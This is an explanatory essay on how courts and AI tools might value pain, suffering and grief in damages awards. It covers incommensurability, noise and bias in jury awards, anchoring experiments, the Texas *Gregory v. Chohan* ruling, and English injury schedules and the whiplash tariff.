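# AI and the valuation of pain, suffering and grief

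## What damages for pain, suffering and grief are for, and why no price fixes them

Courts, insurers and compensation funds award nonpecuniary damages for harms other than lost money, such as pain, distress, lost enjoyment of life and grief. American lawyers call these harms noneconomic. They have no market price, and in common-law countries juries or judges have mostly set the sum by their sense of what is fair. *Smart courts* (Clifford, 2026) describes a growing use of machine learning in Ontario's civil justice system to classify disputes, predict their course and "price" them. Whether an AI model should suggest a sum for someone's pain depends on what the sum is for and whether a correct figure exists.

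### One broken leg

Suppose a careless driver hits a forty-year-old woman on her bicycle and breaks her leg. The bone heals badly, and using stairs hurts for the rest of her life. Her hospital bills, three months of lost wages and the bent bicycle are pecuniary losses, and receipts and payslips show the amounts for most of them.

Lawyers divide what remains into several categories. *Pain and suffering* covers the physical pain and the mental anguish that comes with it. *Loss of amenity*, close to what American courts call loss of enjoyment of life, covers the things she can no longer do, such as hill walking. *Emotional distress* is mental harm, which people can suffer even without bodily injury. In her case it might be a lasting fear of traffic. If the driver had killed her, her family might have claimed for *bereavement*, which the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong described as compensation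 for "grief and loss of society and guidance".

The categories of these damages, known as heads, vary from place to place. The English Law Commission's *Damages for Personal Injury* (1995) treated pain and suffering and loss of amenity as heads still in use, and loss of expectation of life as defunct. Canadian courts customarily set a single figure for all the heads together. Justice Dickson approved this practice in the Supreme Court's leading case, *Andrews v Grand & Toy* (1978), because the heads overlap, since being in pain is itself a loss of amenity. Illinois juries award a separate sum for each head. In *An Exploration of "Noneconomic" Damages in Civil Jury Awards*, Kritzer, Liu and Vidmar (2014) cite a verdict over a serious staph infection that gave $350,000 for loss of a normal life, $200,000 for pain and suffering, $175,000 for emotional distress and $50,000 for disfigurement,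 compared with medical expenses of $39,444. They object to the habit of calling all of this "pain and suffering".

Medical bills can be a poor guide to how much to award for pain and suffering. Lillian Walters, a mother of four who did not work outside the home, went into hospital for a low-risk thyroid operation. After many further surgeries, she was left with a replacement oesophagus made from a piece of her colon. Eating hurt, and food came back up if she lay flat. Her economic loss was about $59,000 in medical costs. The jury awarded $2 million, so the nonpecuniary damages were about 33 times her economic loss. That ratio looks extreme, but the award looks much less so given that she could expect to live that way for forty years.

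### What the money is for

Damages are usually justified as compensation. A standard federal jury instruction, reproduced in *What's It Worth?* (Hans 2014), tells jurors that compensatory damages "seek to make the plaintiff whole" and must be neither inadequate nor excessive. *Compensation and Commensurability* (Radin 1993) explains that, taken literally, this would make the victim indifferent between having the injury with the money and having neither. For the cyclist, that means the smallest sum for which she would have agreed to the bad leg beforehand. We can suppose it is $300,000, though there may be no such sum.

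Economists who see damages as a way to deter carelessness calculate them differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that bad driving gives each of 10,000 cyclists a one-in-10,000 chance of such a leg, and each would pay $6 to remove the risk of the pain that comes with it. Together they would pay $60,000 to prevent the pain of one such injury, so a driver who causes one should have to pay $60,000 for it. Judge Richard Posner argued along these lines that without damages for pain there would be more negligence and more pain. The legal economist Alan Schwartz started from much the same view of people as rational maximisers but concluded that damages for pain should be zero. He argued that money is worth less to people once they are hurt and that nobody buys insurance against future pain, so the makers of defective products should not have to provide it through the courts. Radin replies that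 people may decline such insurance because they reject the idea that money could replace freedom from pain, not because they have calculated that it is a bad buy.

In *Andrews*, Dickson gave the money a more modest purpose, which is to serve "a useful function" by making up for what the claimant has lost in the only way possible. For the cyclist, that might mean $15,000 for a swimming-pool membership and an electric bicycle. This approach gives odd results in extreme cases. A permanently unconscious claimant should get little or nothing, because nothing can comfort them. The rival "conceptual" approach gives every human faculty an objective value, so it would award that claimant full damages. The Supreme Court of Canada noted in 1996 that the conceptual method is extremely simple but ignores the victim's own situation.

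Radin prefers to see the payment as redress. By making the wrongdoer pay, a court shows publicly that the victim has rights and that the wrongdoer disregarded them. The seriousness of the wrong then matters as well as that of the injury, so a driver who was reading messages might owe more than one dazzled by the sun for the same leg injury. Under the kind of social insurance scheme that the legal scholar Richard Abel favours, the driver's fault would not matter. The state would meet the cyclist's needs whatever caused them and pay nothing for pain.

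So damages for the same leg injury can be $300,000, $60,000, $15,000 or nothing without any error in arithmetic. A model trained on past awards learns from the decisions of judges and jurors who held different views of this kind, often without stating which.

### No common scale, no price, or only a rough one

A long tradition in law and philosophy holds that no argument, however good, can settle the figure, because suffering and money are *incommensurable*, meaning they lack a common measure. As Dickson wrote in *Andrews*, "There is no medium of exchange for happiness." But "incommensurable" covers several claims, which have different implications for a court that has to name a sum.

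Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale has units, like a yardstick, so it can show how much more there is of one thing than of another. Her public policy example, for which she cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein among others, is a government that must weigh the cost of safety equipment against workers' lives and has no true unit for comparing them. Chang argues that things can still be ranked without a unit, provided one says in what respect. Almost everyone would rank paraplegia above a broken leg for the damage it does to a life. Jurors may think in roughly this way. Hans and the psychologist Valerie Reyna propose that a juror first judges whether the deserved award is low, medium or high and only then looks for a number to match.

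An institution with no price to refer to can still rank its awards correctly, giving more for paraplegia than for a leg injury, but the ranking doesn't determine how large the awards should be. If every award in the country were tripled, the ranking would stay the same.

A second claim is that treating some things as exchangeable for money is incompatible with having them. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents his argument that the indignation most people would feel is part of what it is to have a marriage, and that someone who regards companionship and money as exchangeable is not capable of that kind of companionship. Raz does not hold that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason.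 Chang objects that the incommensurability seems to hold only for people who take part in the convention against exchanging the two. She also objects that the refusal to exchange runs only one way, since people who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay for one if they could. This suggests that friendship ranks above money, at least up to some very large sum, and so can be compared with it. Radin, who sides with Raz, asked her law students whether a man who takes a distant job for an extra $100,000, forgoing his wife's company, has put a price on that company. The students split, and she found no argument that moved either group.

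Radin worries that regularly paying damages "for" injuries, in a society that buys and sells most things, could lead people to think of freedom from pain as one more commodity. Abel would abolish damages for pain partly for this reason. Radin is wary of schedules (published tables of sums for each type of injury) built from past awards, because they would write a scale into law before anyone had asked whether people accept one. She admits that she does not know how to find out whether the law has this effect, so for now her fear is a plausible guess. If it is correct, the form of a payment matters as much as its size, and a machine that quotes a figure for grief on request could do harm that a jury's one-off verdict for the same amount would not.

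The third, milder claim is that a scale exists but is imprecise. Suppose the cyclist, after thinking it over, cannot say whether the injured leg plus $100,000 leaves her better or worse off than no injury. If the two were exactly equal, another $500 would make the injury plus the money the better option. But she still cannot say which is better, so they are not exactly equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument and disagree about what it shows. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise by nature, Chang that the options are "on a par", and John Broome that one option may be better but our words are too vague to settle which. A court faces a similar problem on each view. Fifty dollars is plainly too little for the leg and fifty million plainly too much, but there is a wide range between them that no amount of thought will narrow to a single figure.

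A court can rationally choose any figure within the band. On one account of rational choice, which the encyclopedia calls maximization, an option is justified as long as no alternative is better. But if courts choose afresh each time, one cyclist can receive $40,000 and another $120,000 for the same leg injury. Broome advises individuals in this predicament to stick to the earlier choice or openly repudiate it. Dickson gave courts much the same advice, which lets precedent settle the figure that the scale leaves open. He wrote that the award must be "arbitrary or conventional", with fairness gauged by earlier decisions.

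### Paying without claiming equivalence

None of this shows that courts should award nothing. Radin replies to the sceptic that paying damages need not imply that the harm and the money are equal in value. The legal scholar Louis Jaffe had suggested in 1953 that, because our society values money so highly, paying it is a way to show that the recognition of the harm is sincere. A court can award $60,000 for the leg to express that the wrong was serious.

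The reply gives a good reason for a payment but leaves its size open. Jaffe thought the indeterminacy itself counted against paying. The American Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, denies that any scale measures suffering but then refers to a "very rough correspondence" between the suffering and the sum, so it supports the reply only in part. Still, redress constrains the figures in one way. If the sum shows how seriously a community takes a wrong, a claimant who gets a third of what a neighbour got for the same wrong has reason to feel insulted, whatever the right level may be.

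### Noise and bias

That complaint is about *noise*, unwanted differences between awards for similar cases. *Bias* is an error that pushes awards in the same direction across many cases. Suppose two courts each decide five claims for the cyclist's leg. Court A awards $20,000, $35,000, $50,000, $65,000 and $80,000. Court B awards $24,000, $25,000 three times, and $26,000.

| | Average award | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical error if $50,000 is right | Typical error if $25,000 is right |
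|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | $50,000 | $21,200 | $21,200 | $32,800 |
| Court B | $25,000 | $600 | $25,000 | $600 |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, and its square equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Anyone with a list of the awards can calculate the noise. Measuring the bias also requires a right figure, and the arguments about incommensurability are about whether one exists. If the judges of Court A all adopted a model's suggestion of $25,000, their noise would fall to zero, and their typical error would either fall to zero too or rise from $21,200 to $25,000, depending on what the right figure is.

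In England, the Law Commission recommended in 1999 that nonpecuniary awards above £3,000 be raised by a factor of between 1.5 and 2, as the Court of Appeal recorded in *Heil v Rankin* (2000). Comparing the awards with one another could not have shown that they were too low, since awards can be consistent with one another and still all be too low. The court did raise them, though Lewis (2001), in *Increasing the Price of Pain*, points out that the change was less radical than some had hoped and affected only the small minority of claims that involve serious injury. The legal scholar David Campbell objects that such damages have no basis in the common law of compensation. If he is right, there was no proper level for the court to restore.

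### Reporting, predicting and recommending

A model can do at least three things with a damages figure, and people easily confuse them. It can report past awards in similar cases, predict what a particular court will probably award, or recommend what the court ought to award.

The same number can serve as a report, a prediction or a recommendation. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests how well software predicts nonpecuniary awards at the European Court of Human Rights. One of the simple methods it includes for comparison finds the 20 most similar earlier judgments, each sharing at least one violated article with the new case, and takes the median award. A lawyer who reads the 20 judgments has a report of earlier awards. The median is a prediction when it is used to forecast the new award, and it becomes a recommendation once a judge treats it as the proper sum for the applicant.

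Other designs come closer to making recommendations. In *Soppia*, Araujo (2025), who works at a regional labour court in Brazil, offers structured prompts that take a language model through the Brazilian labour code's 12 criteria for nonpecuniary damages, so that the assessment gives each criterion proper weight. *Assessment of damages ex machina?*, a lawyer's paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that assessing damages is more than a prediction problem. For bereavement and injured reputations, it proposes that models reveal patterns in past decisions and help judges to be consistent, while a person makes the decision.

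Each role also needs its own check. A report can be checked against court records, and a prediction against the eventual award, but a recommendation can only be judged by the reasons for it. Radin mentions that pain from medical malpractice had seemed to be valued more highly in American awards than pain from car accidents. An accurate report would show that gap and a good predictor would reproduce it, but anyone who recommends a sum for the cyclist has to decide whether the gap was ever justified.

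## How far jury awards vary, and how suggested figures move them

American jurors get very little guidance on how to value someone's pain in money. *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* (Avraham, 2006) quotes a standard instruction that no objective guidelines exist and that jurors' only real measuring stick is their "collective enlightened conscience". Jurors cannot be told what other juries awarded for similar injuries. Courts generally bar lawyers from asking jurors how much they would want for going through the same thing, but some let jurors set an amount per day and multiply it by the number of days the plaintiff can expect to live. The judge can reduce an award that "shocks the conscience". England almost entirely stopped using juries to set these awards in 1966, when the Court of Appeal held that juries could not produce uniform and predictable awards.

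Many people compare the American system to a lottery. Avraham repeats a story from the legal scholar Jeffrey O'Connell about a hospital that offered a child $85,000 when the claim was filed and $425,000 after ten days of trial. The hospital settled for $500,000 while the jury was out, then learned that the jury had been about to reject the claim. The uncertainty in that case was mostly about whether the hospital would pay at all. Researchers need many people to price the same harm to measure how much uncertainty comes from the pricing itself, but courts try each case only once.

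### The same cases on three scales

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein 1998) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment concerned punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant, so it bears only indirectly on pain and grief. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade 1997) gives a non-technical account with more of the legal argument.

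The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid each of them $35. They wrote ten short cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. Each case had one version with a medium-sized company and one with a large company, and four cases also varied how serious the harm was, which made 28 versions in all. Each person read one version of each case and assumed that the company already owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely it should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars, with no upper limit.

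Demographic groups agreed closely on the punishment scale. The researchers averaged the ratings of men, women, rich, poor, young, old, white, black and Hispanic respondents separately and compared how each group ordered the 28 versions. The median correlation between groups was 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Women's ratings were about 0.4 of a point more severe than men's, but women put the cases in almost the same order.

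Averages over large groups hide a lot of disagreement between individuals, and a jury has only twelve members. So the researchers built "synthetic juries". For each version of a case, they drew twelve answers at random from the people who had used the same scale. They treated the median answer as the verdict, because earlier research suggested that the median opinion before discussion predicts a group's verdict fairly well. They did this for all 28 versions, then repeated it with new random juries. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts shows how far the outcome depends on the case rather than on who is on the jury. They made 60 sets of verdicts for each scale and took the typical correlation.

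| Scale | Agreement between juries of 12 | Agreement between juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars, no upper limit | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The squared correlation between two sets of verdicts, which is the share of the variation in one that the other predicts, is about 79 per cent for punishment ratings and about 18 per cent for dollars. In the most heavily punished version, in which the plaintiff, Joan, sued a large company over a serious injury, the median verdict was $2 million, and the 95 per cent range for synthetic juries ran from $500,000 to $15 million. Two companies that had done the same thing could therefore have paid sums that differed by a factor of thirty, even though people agreed that the conduct deserved close to the maximum punishment.

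Company size explained some of the variation in dollar awards. The average award was about $1,010,000 against large companies and about $526,000 against medium ones, although company size had no significant effect on the outrage or punishment ratings. People evidently thought that it takes more money to punish a bigger company. But company size varies only between cases, so it cannot explain why juries disagreed about the same case.

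### Why money is a hard scale to use

Psychologists have long known that people give erratic answers on scales like this. In studies of brightness or loudness, the experimenter usually fixes a reference point, called a *modulus*, for example by telling everyone to call one sound "5" and rate the others in proportion. Without a modulus, each person makes one up. One listener might give a sound 200 where another gives it 10. If the first then gives a louder sound 500, the second will probably give it about 25. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, even though their numbers differ by a factor of about 20.

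Sunstein and colleagues argue that a juror choosing a dollar figure is in the same position. We can write the award as *m* × *s*, where *s* is how serious the case seems and *m* is the juror's private modulus, the number that converts seriousness into dollars. Jurors largely agree on *s*, but they get no guidance at trial on what *m* should be.

Two jurors, Anna and Ben, both think that losing a foot is three times as bad as the cyclist's broken leg. Anna would give $60,000 for the leg and $180,000 for the foot. Ben would give $15,000 and $45,000. If the leg case goes to jurors like Anna and the foot case to jurors like Ben, the cyclist gets $60,000 and the person who lost a foot gets $45,000. The worse injury gets the smaller award, even though all the jurors agree on which is worse. More evidence about the foot wouldn't fix this, because the jurors differ only in how many dollars they would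 give for the same injury.

Scales of this type also produce lopsided results. A sum cannot fall below zero but has no ceiling, so a few very large answers stretch the top of the range. The spread tends to grow in proportion to the average, so the most serious cases also vary the most in dollars. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues studied real punitive awards and found that the logarithm of the award was fairly predictable from the features of the case. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but point out that people pay and receive awards in dollars. An error of only half a unit on a base-ten logarithmic scale can turn a $100,000 award into one of about $316,000.

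A smaller source of error is judging a case in isolation. Each respondent judged the first case before opening a booklet with the other nine, and tended to rate it towards the middle of the 0-to-6 scale. When people had other cases for comparison, they rated serious cases as more serious and mild ones as milder. Real jurors hear only one case and have no others to compare it with.

To reduce this variation, the researchers fitted a curve that converted average punishment ratings into the whole sample's median dollar figure. They then applied it to the ratings of juries that had only rated punishment. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings came closer to the sample's median than the awards of juries that had named dollar figures directly, and the direct awards were typically off by more than twice as much. In one version of Joan's case, with a median of about $1 million, the direct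 awards missed the median by $913,000 on average and the converted ratings by $402,000. The researchers tested the curve on the same sample they used to fit it, which probably made it look slightly more accurate than it is, but the gap is large.

A legal system that adopted this method would still have to decide where the curve comes from. Sunstein and colleagues say it could come from a survey of the public, which they call "predictable populism", or from experts who know how a given sum affects a company. They add that if people's moral judgements are the wrong basis for punishment, a specialist body could take over the whole decision. All of these options would reduce noise, but they could lead to very different levels of damages. An AI model that turned descriptions of injuries into sums would contain such a curve, whether or not anyone had openly chosen it.

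### When jurors talk to each other

The synthetic jurors never met, so their verdicts could not show whether discussion pulls extreme jurors towards the middle. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), using more than 500 mock juries of six people. Jurors first wrote down their own judgement and then deliberated until they agreed on a verdict.

Discussion increased the variation. On a rating scale, juries that began low tended to end up lower, and those that began high ended up higher. When jurors used dollars, the verdicts mostly rose, often by a lot, which the researchers called a *severity shift*. In more than a quarter of the juries, the final sum was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand. If real juries behave like this, the synthetic juries understate how much dollar verdicts vary, because a median cannot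 exceed the highest answer in the group.

These results call for caution. The participants in the 1998 study read brief summaries and heard no lawyers or witnesses, and lawyers can keep some unusual jurors off a real jury. All the cases involved products that had injured customers, and people might agree less about civil rights cases, for example. Exxon paid for the 1998 experiment while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The authors thanked the company and stated that it was not responsible for their analysis. When the US Supreme Court cut the *Valdez* damages in 2008, it mentioned this line of research but declined to rely on it because Exxon had funded part of it.

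The funding seems a better reason to doubt the size of the problem in real courtrooms than to doubt the mechanism. Psychologists had already shown, in experiments with lights and sounds in which no oil company had a stake, that people disagree widely when a scale has no modulus (a reference point with a set value).

### Awards for pain in real cases

In one respect, compensation for pain should be easier to set than punishment, because jurors are supposed to consider what happened to the victim, which medical evidence can describe, rather than how much the defendant deserves to suffer. But jurors use the same dollar scale for both, and Sunstein and colleagues expected it to cause the same trouble. This matters because pain and suffering makes up roughly half of total awards in some areas of personal injury law, according to Avraham.

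The classic field study is *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989), by the policy researcher Randall Bovbjerg, the economist Frank Sloan and the lawyer James Blumstein. They collected jury awards for personal injury in Florida and Kansas City and sorted the injuries on a nine-point severity scale. More severe injuries generally brought more money, and severity alone explained about two-fifths of the variation in awards. Avraham counts their work among the studies showing that awards for pain are not entirely random. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reached a similar view in 1988 after examining more than 10,000 closed product liability claims, in which payments for pain varied systematically with the type of injury and the victim's financial losses.

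Explaining 40 per cent of the variance in awards is respectable for social science, but knowing the severity of an injury does not help much in predicting a single award. Because 60 per cent of the variance remains, the typical error is still the square root of 0.6, or about 77 per cent, of what it would be for someone who knew nothing about the case and always guessed the average.

The remaining three-fifths can't all be called noise, because a nine-point scale puts quite different injuries in the same category. Victims within each category also differ in age, pain and prospects, and a jury may have good reason to treat them differently. Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998) point out in *Juror Judgments* that archives of verdicts can reveal little about whether juries treat similar cases differently, which is why researchers use simulations that hold the injury constant. Verdicts are also an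 unusual sample, because most claims settle, and those that reach a jury are often the ones whose value the two sides could not agree on. The field data show that severity matters and put a rough ceiling on the noise, while the experiments show a good deal of noise even when the case is identical, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much of the variation in real awards for pain is unwanted.

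In a study published in 1999, Roselle Wissler, Allen Hart and Michael Saks found that jurors, judges and lawyers judged the severity of injuries in much the same way. This suggests that any advantage judges have comes more from experience of other awards, which gives them something like a shared modulus, than from a better understanding of suffering. *From Meaning to Money* (2018) describes the task as unusually ambiguous for judges and juries alike, because the losses are intangible, the future effects of the injury are uncertain and the law offers little guidance.

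The wording of the question also affects awards. Avraham cites an experiment by Edward McCaffery, Kahneman and Matthew Spitzer in which awards for pain roughly doubled when jurors thought of themselves as the plaintiff, although the injury and evidence were the same. Courts have mostly forbidden lawyers to ask jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place, but jurors may do so unprompted. If damages aim to leave the victim indifferent between being injured with compensation and not being injured, the higher figures might be more accurate.

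### "The more you ask for, the more you get"

A juror without a modulus will welcome one, and the most obvious candidate is the figure the plaintiff's lawyer asks for. Psychologists call a number an *anchor* when seeing it moves a later estimate towards it.

In a 1996 paper, *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein tested how far a plaintiff's request can move an award. Students read about a woman who was suing her health plan, saying that her birth control pills had given her ovarian cancer. Only the sum she requested varied between students.

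| Sum requested | Average award (approximate) |
|---|---|
| $100 | $990 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 |

The lowest and highest requests were both too extreme to take seriously. Asking for only $100 for cancer still brought the awards down to less than $1,000. The effect levelled off at the top. Raising the request from $5 million to $1 billion increased the average award by only about 11 per cent, but it did not backfire by reducing awards.

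Chapman and Bornstein found that higher requests raised awards without changing how severe jurors thought the harm was. In the terms of the formula above, the request changed *m* but not *s*. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), note that this finding counts against one defence of jurors who are influenced by requests. The defence is that paying attention to a request can be reasonable, because people with worse injuries usually ask for more, so a large request might be evidence of greater harm.

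The same article is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier experiments. Bystranowski and colleagues found 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. In the studies that had a control group, anchors had an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the typical person who had seen a high anchor would give a higher figure than about 72 per cent of those who hadn't. In the studies without a control group, where researchers can only compare one anchor with another, the effect was 0.91 standard deviations. Bystranowski and colleagues saw signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published, so both figures may be somewhat too high. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor influence the size of the effect.

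Anchors can come from legal caps on damages, expert witnesses, evidence that a judge has ruled inadmissible, and even an award in a similar case on a television court show. Birte Englich and colleagues ran a series of experiments on criminal sentencing, with participants who included professional judges. Participants moved towards prison terms that a journalist or a computer science student had suggested, and they followed the prosecutor's demand even when they knew it had been generated at random. So labelling a model's figure as only illustrative may do little to reduce its influence.

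The way a lawyer expresses a request can also affect the award. In one experiment, 180 people eligible for jury service read the same injury case with a request for $175,000, or for $240 a day, $7,300 a month or $10 an hour over two years, which all come to about the same total. A control group saw no request. The hourly rate led to higher and more variable awards than the monthly rate or no request. The lump sum also led to higher awards than those two. Some courts allow lawyers to request a daily rate, apparently because they see it as only a way to calculate the total.

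Psychologists disagree about why anchors work. One theory is that a juror considers whether the suggested number could be right and so recalls evidence that supports it, which then influences their later thinking. Another is that the number doesn't change the juror's beliefs about the injury, only their sense of what counts as a large or small amount of money. Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence favours neither theory and each may explain some cases. Chapman and Bornstein's finding about severity fits the second theory better. If that theory is right, telling jurors to think harder about the injury would not help much, because the anchor doesn't affect how they see the injury.

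Anchors can also make awards more consistent. Awards vary more when each lawyer requests a different figure, but they would cluster around a single figure if every jury saw it. Sunstein and colleagues warn that this predictability has a drawback, because the anchor will often be arbitrary. A model that gave every court similar figures would make this trade-off between noise and bias on a large scale.

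### When jurors push back

Trial lawyers worry about asking for too much, and some researchers have reported a *boomerang effect*, in which a greedy request makes the plaintiff less credible and lowers the award. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* describes an experiment by Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler in which mock jurors considered requests of $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering. The lowest request produced the lowest awards and the middle request led to higher ones, but people saw the highest request as overreaching and reacted badly to it. In Chapman and Bornstein's experiment, even a $1 billion request did not backfire. The cases and the jurors were different, and there may be no single point at which a request becomes ridiculous.

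If the defence lawyer doesn't suggest an amount, the jury hears only the plaintiff's figure. If the lawyer suggests a lower one, the jury may take it as an admission that something is owed. *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) used jury simulations to study this problem. Bystranowski and colleagues report that participants' awards moved towards even extremely high requests, so defendants can't safely count on an excessive request to backfire.

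A second number might weaken the effect of the first, but this is unproven. An earlier meta-analysis of anchoring in negotiations, by Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie, found a smaller effect where other figures were available, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of these experiments leave out the arguments that real jurors have with each other. Shari Diamond and colleagues could study those directly because Arizona courts had let researchers film civil juries deliberating. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (2011), they looked at 31 cases and found that jurors often resisted the lawyers' figures instead of simply adjusting them a little, and were especially sceptical of the plaintiff's.

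This is the best evidence that experiments overstate the effect of anchors, but the effect could still be considerable. Jurors may be influenced even by a request they openly reject. For example, a jury might dismiss a request for $1 million, award $300,000 and feel that it had been tough, when it would have awarded $100,000 without the request. The recordings cannot rule this out, because no second jury heard the same case without the request. Bystranowski and colleagues cite the Arizona study among those that support anchoring in real cases.

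### From a sense of severity to a number

Hans and Reyna's 2011 model would explain much of this. In it, jurors decide whether an award should be low, medium or high before they look for a number. The model comes from *fuzzy-trace theory*, which holds that people store information both as exact details and as *gist*, or essential meaning. Hans and Reyna think jurors rely mainly on gist when they set damages.

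A juror first decides whether the plaintiff deserves damages at all, then chooses a rough size for the award, and finally picks a number that feels about that size. Two jurors might agree that the cyclist's permanently painful leg calls for a medium award but still pick very different numbers. If one thinks of a year's salary as a medium amount and the other thinks of the price of a house, they might arrive at $50,000 and $350,000.

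This explains how people can agree closely about cases but differ widely on dollar amounts. It also explains why meaningful numbers might have more influence than meaningless ones. Comparing $50,000 to a year's salary gives the juror some sense of how much money it is, which a bare figure does not. The preliminary evidence that relevance affects how strong an anchor is fits this idea.

Two other models describe the same last step differently. In Kahneman and colleagues' account of punitive damages, jurors feel outrage, combine it with the harm to form an intention to punish, and then convert that intention into dollars. The psychologist Reid Hastie generalised this account in 2011. In his version, the juror forms an intention to compensate or punish, starts from a number in the surroundings, and adjusts it for the other evidence, usually by too little. Hans and Reyna's juror, by contrast,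 already has a rough size in mind and can reject a number that doesn't fit it.

The Arizona jurors who dismissed lawyers' requests resemble Hans and Reyna's jurors, while the students who gave $990 for cancer resemble Hastie's. Perhaps people reason in both ways, depending on how firm their sense of the right amount is. If jurors have a stable sense of severity and only have trouble converting it into dollars, then information about what amounts of money mean could help them express their own judgement. In experiments by Saks and colleagues, awards for pain varied less when jurors saw what others had received. But if jurors mostly start from whatever number they see, a suggested figure partly replaces their judgement.

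### Fighter jets and paintings

Lawyers for defendants have used this research to argue for limits on what plaintiffs' lawyers may tell a jury. In *Summation Anchoring*, Behrens, Silverman and Appel argue that requests for unjustifiably high sums in closing speeches are highly effective, especially with sympathetic jurors who have no objective way to value pain. They also call the practice wasteful, because judges often reduce the awards later. They work for a firm that defends companies, and their article deals only with anchors that are too high. The $100 request in Chapman and Bornstein's experiment suggests that a very low figure from the defence could harm a plaintiff just as much.

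The Supreme Court of Texas reviewed a jury's award for grief in *Gregory v. Chohan* (2023). Bhupinder Deol, a truck driver, died in a pile-up after another truck jackknifed on an icy highway. The jury awarded his family just over $15 million for grief and other noneconomic losses. In the closing argument, the family's lawyer had mentioned a $71 million fighter jet and a $186 million Mark Rothko painting. The lawyer had also asked the jury to give two cents for each of the 650 million miles that the trucking company's vehicles drove in a year, which comes to $13 million.

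The court ordered a new trial. Justice Jimmy Blacklock, writing for a plurality, condemned these comparisons as having nothing to do with the family's loss. If damages depended on how far a company's trucks drive, a company with twice as many trucks would owe twice as much for the same grief. Blacklock also required a rational connection between the evidence and the amount of the award. It is no longer enough to show that the family suffered and that the sum does not shock the conscience.

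The second requirement is much harder to meet than the first. A witness can describe sleepless nights, a marriage of many years and children who will not speak about their father, but this testimony doesn't establish a dollar amount. Justice John Devine agreed that there should be a new trial but objected that the plurality was asking for something nearly impossible. If the argument about incommensurability is even partly right, Devine has a point, because no evidence about a family's grief can show how to convert it into dollars.

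Georgia enacted a narrower rule in April 2025. Lawyers in injury and death cases there may argue for a particular sum for noneconomic damages only after the evidence has closed. The argument must relate rationally to the evidence, and it may not refer to objects or values that have no rational connection to the facts, which rules out the jet and the painting. A lawyer may still ask for $15 million, and in the experiments a request alone was enough to move the award.

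## Published schedules: the English whiplash tariff and the Milan tables

Jurors mostly agree on how serious an injury is, but nobody tells them how much money to award for a given degree of seriousness. A published schedule sets those amounts in advance. England and Wales, Italy and Ireland all use schedules, so lawyers there can work out roughly what an injury is worth before going to court. A schedule is in effect a simple public model that takes a few facts about an injury and returns a sum. The experience of judges, insurers and claimants with schedules is therefore some guide to what would happen if they used figures from AI models.

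### Ranges drawn from past awards

English judges usually start from the Judicial College Guidelines, a book that lists a range of sums, called a bracket, for each type of injury. According to *Sixteenth edition of the Judicial College Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the brackets reflect sums that courts have awarded, and a short note with each describes the factors that help place a case within it. For example, the bracket for a back injury that lasts 17 months is £5,750 to £10,420 (Scott, 2026, *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*). The judge picks a figure in that range according to how bad the pain was and what it stopped the claimant doing.

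The top of that bracket is less than twice the bottom, which leaves far less room for disagreement than the synthetic juries had when they set punitive damages with no upper limit.

The Guidelines do not bind any court. In *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published*, Folan, Allchorne and Fuller (2026) point to the warning in the previous edition's introduction that "no two injuries are the same in their effect". The new edition, published on 9 April 2026, raised most figures by about 8.26 per cent to keep up with the Retail Prices Index. Some lawyers want a different index, but the editorial board has replied that it has no power to switch. Folan and colleagues hope a court will settle the point before the next edition.

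That dispute matters because judges take their figures from the book and the editors take theirs from judges, so inflation is the main thing that changes the sums from one edition to the next. If the sums were too low to begin with, they will tend to stay too low until someone intervenes from outside, as the Court of Appeal did in *Heil v Rankin*.

### A fixed price by the month

Whiplash is a strain of the neck, back or shoulder, typically from the jolt of a car crash. English courts used to value it like any other injury. Ministers thought there were too many claims and that they made motor insurance expensive, so Parliament passed the Civil Liability Act 2018, which lets the government fix the damages in a tariff. The tariff covers whiplash of up to two years from a road accident, and the sum depends on how long the injury lasts. The Ministry of Justice's *The Whiplash Injury (Amendment)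 Regulations 2025* (2025) contain both the original tariff and the current one.

| Duration of injury | Accident before 31 May 2025 | Accident since 31 May 2025 | Current sum with minor psychological injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £240 | £275 | £300 |
| Over 3, up to 6 months | £495 | £565 | £595 |
| Over 6, up to 9 months | £840 | £965 | £1,025 |
| Over 9, up to 12 months | £1,320 | £1,510 | £1,595 |
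| Over 12, up to 15 months | £2,040 | £2,335 | £2,435 |
| Over 15, up to 18 months | £3,005 | £3,445 | £3,550 |
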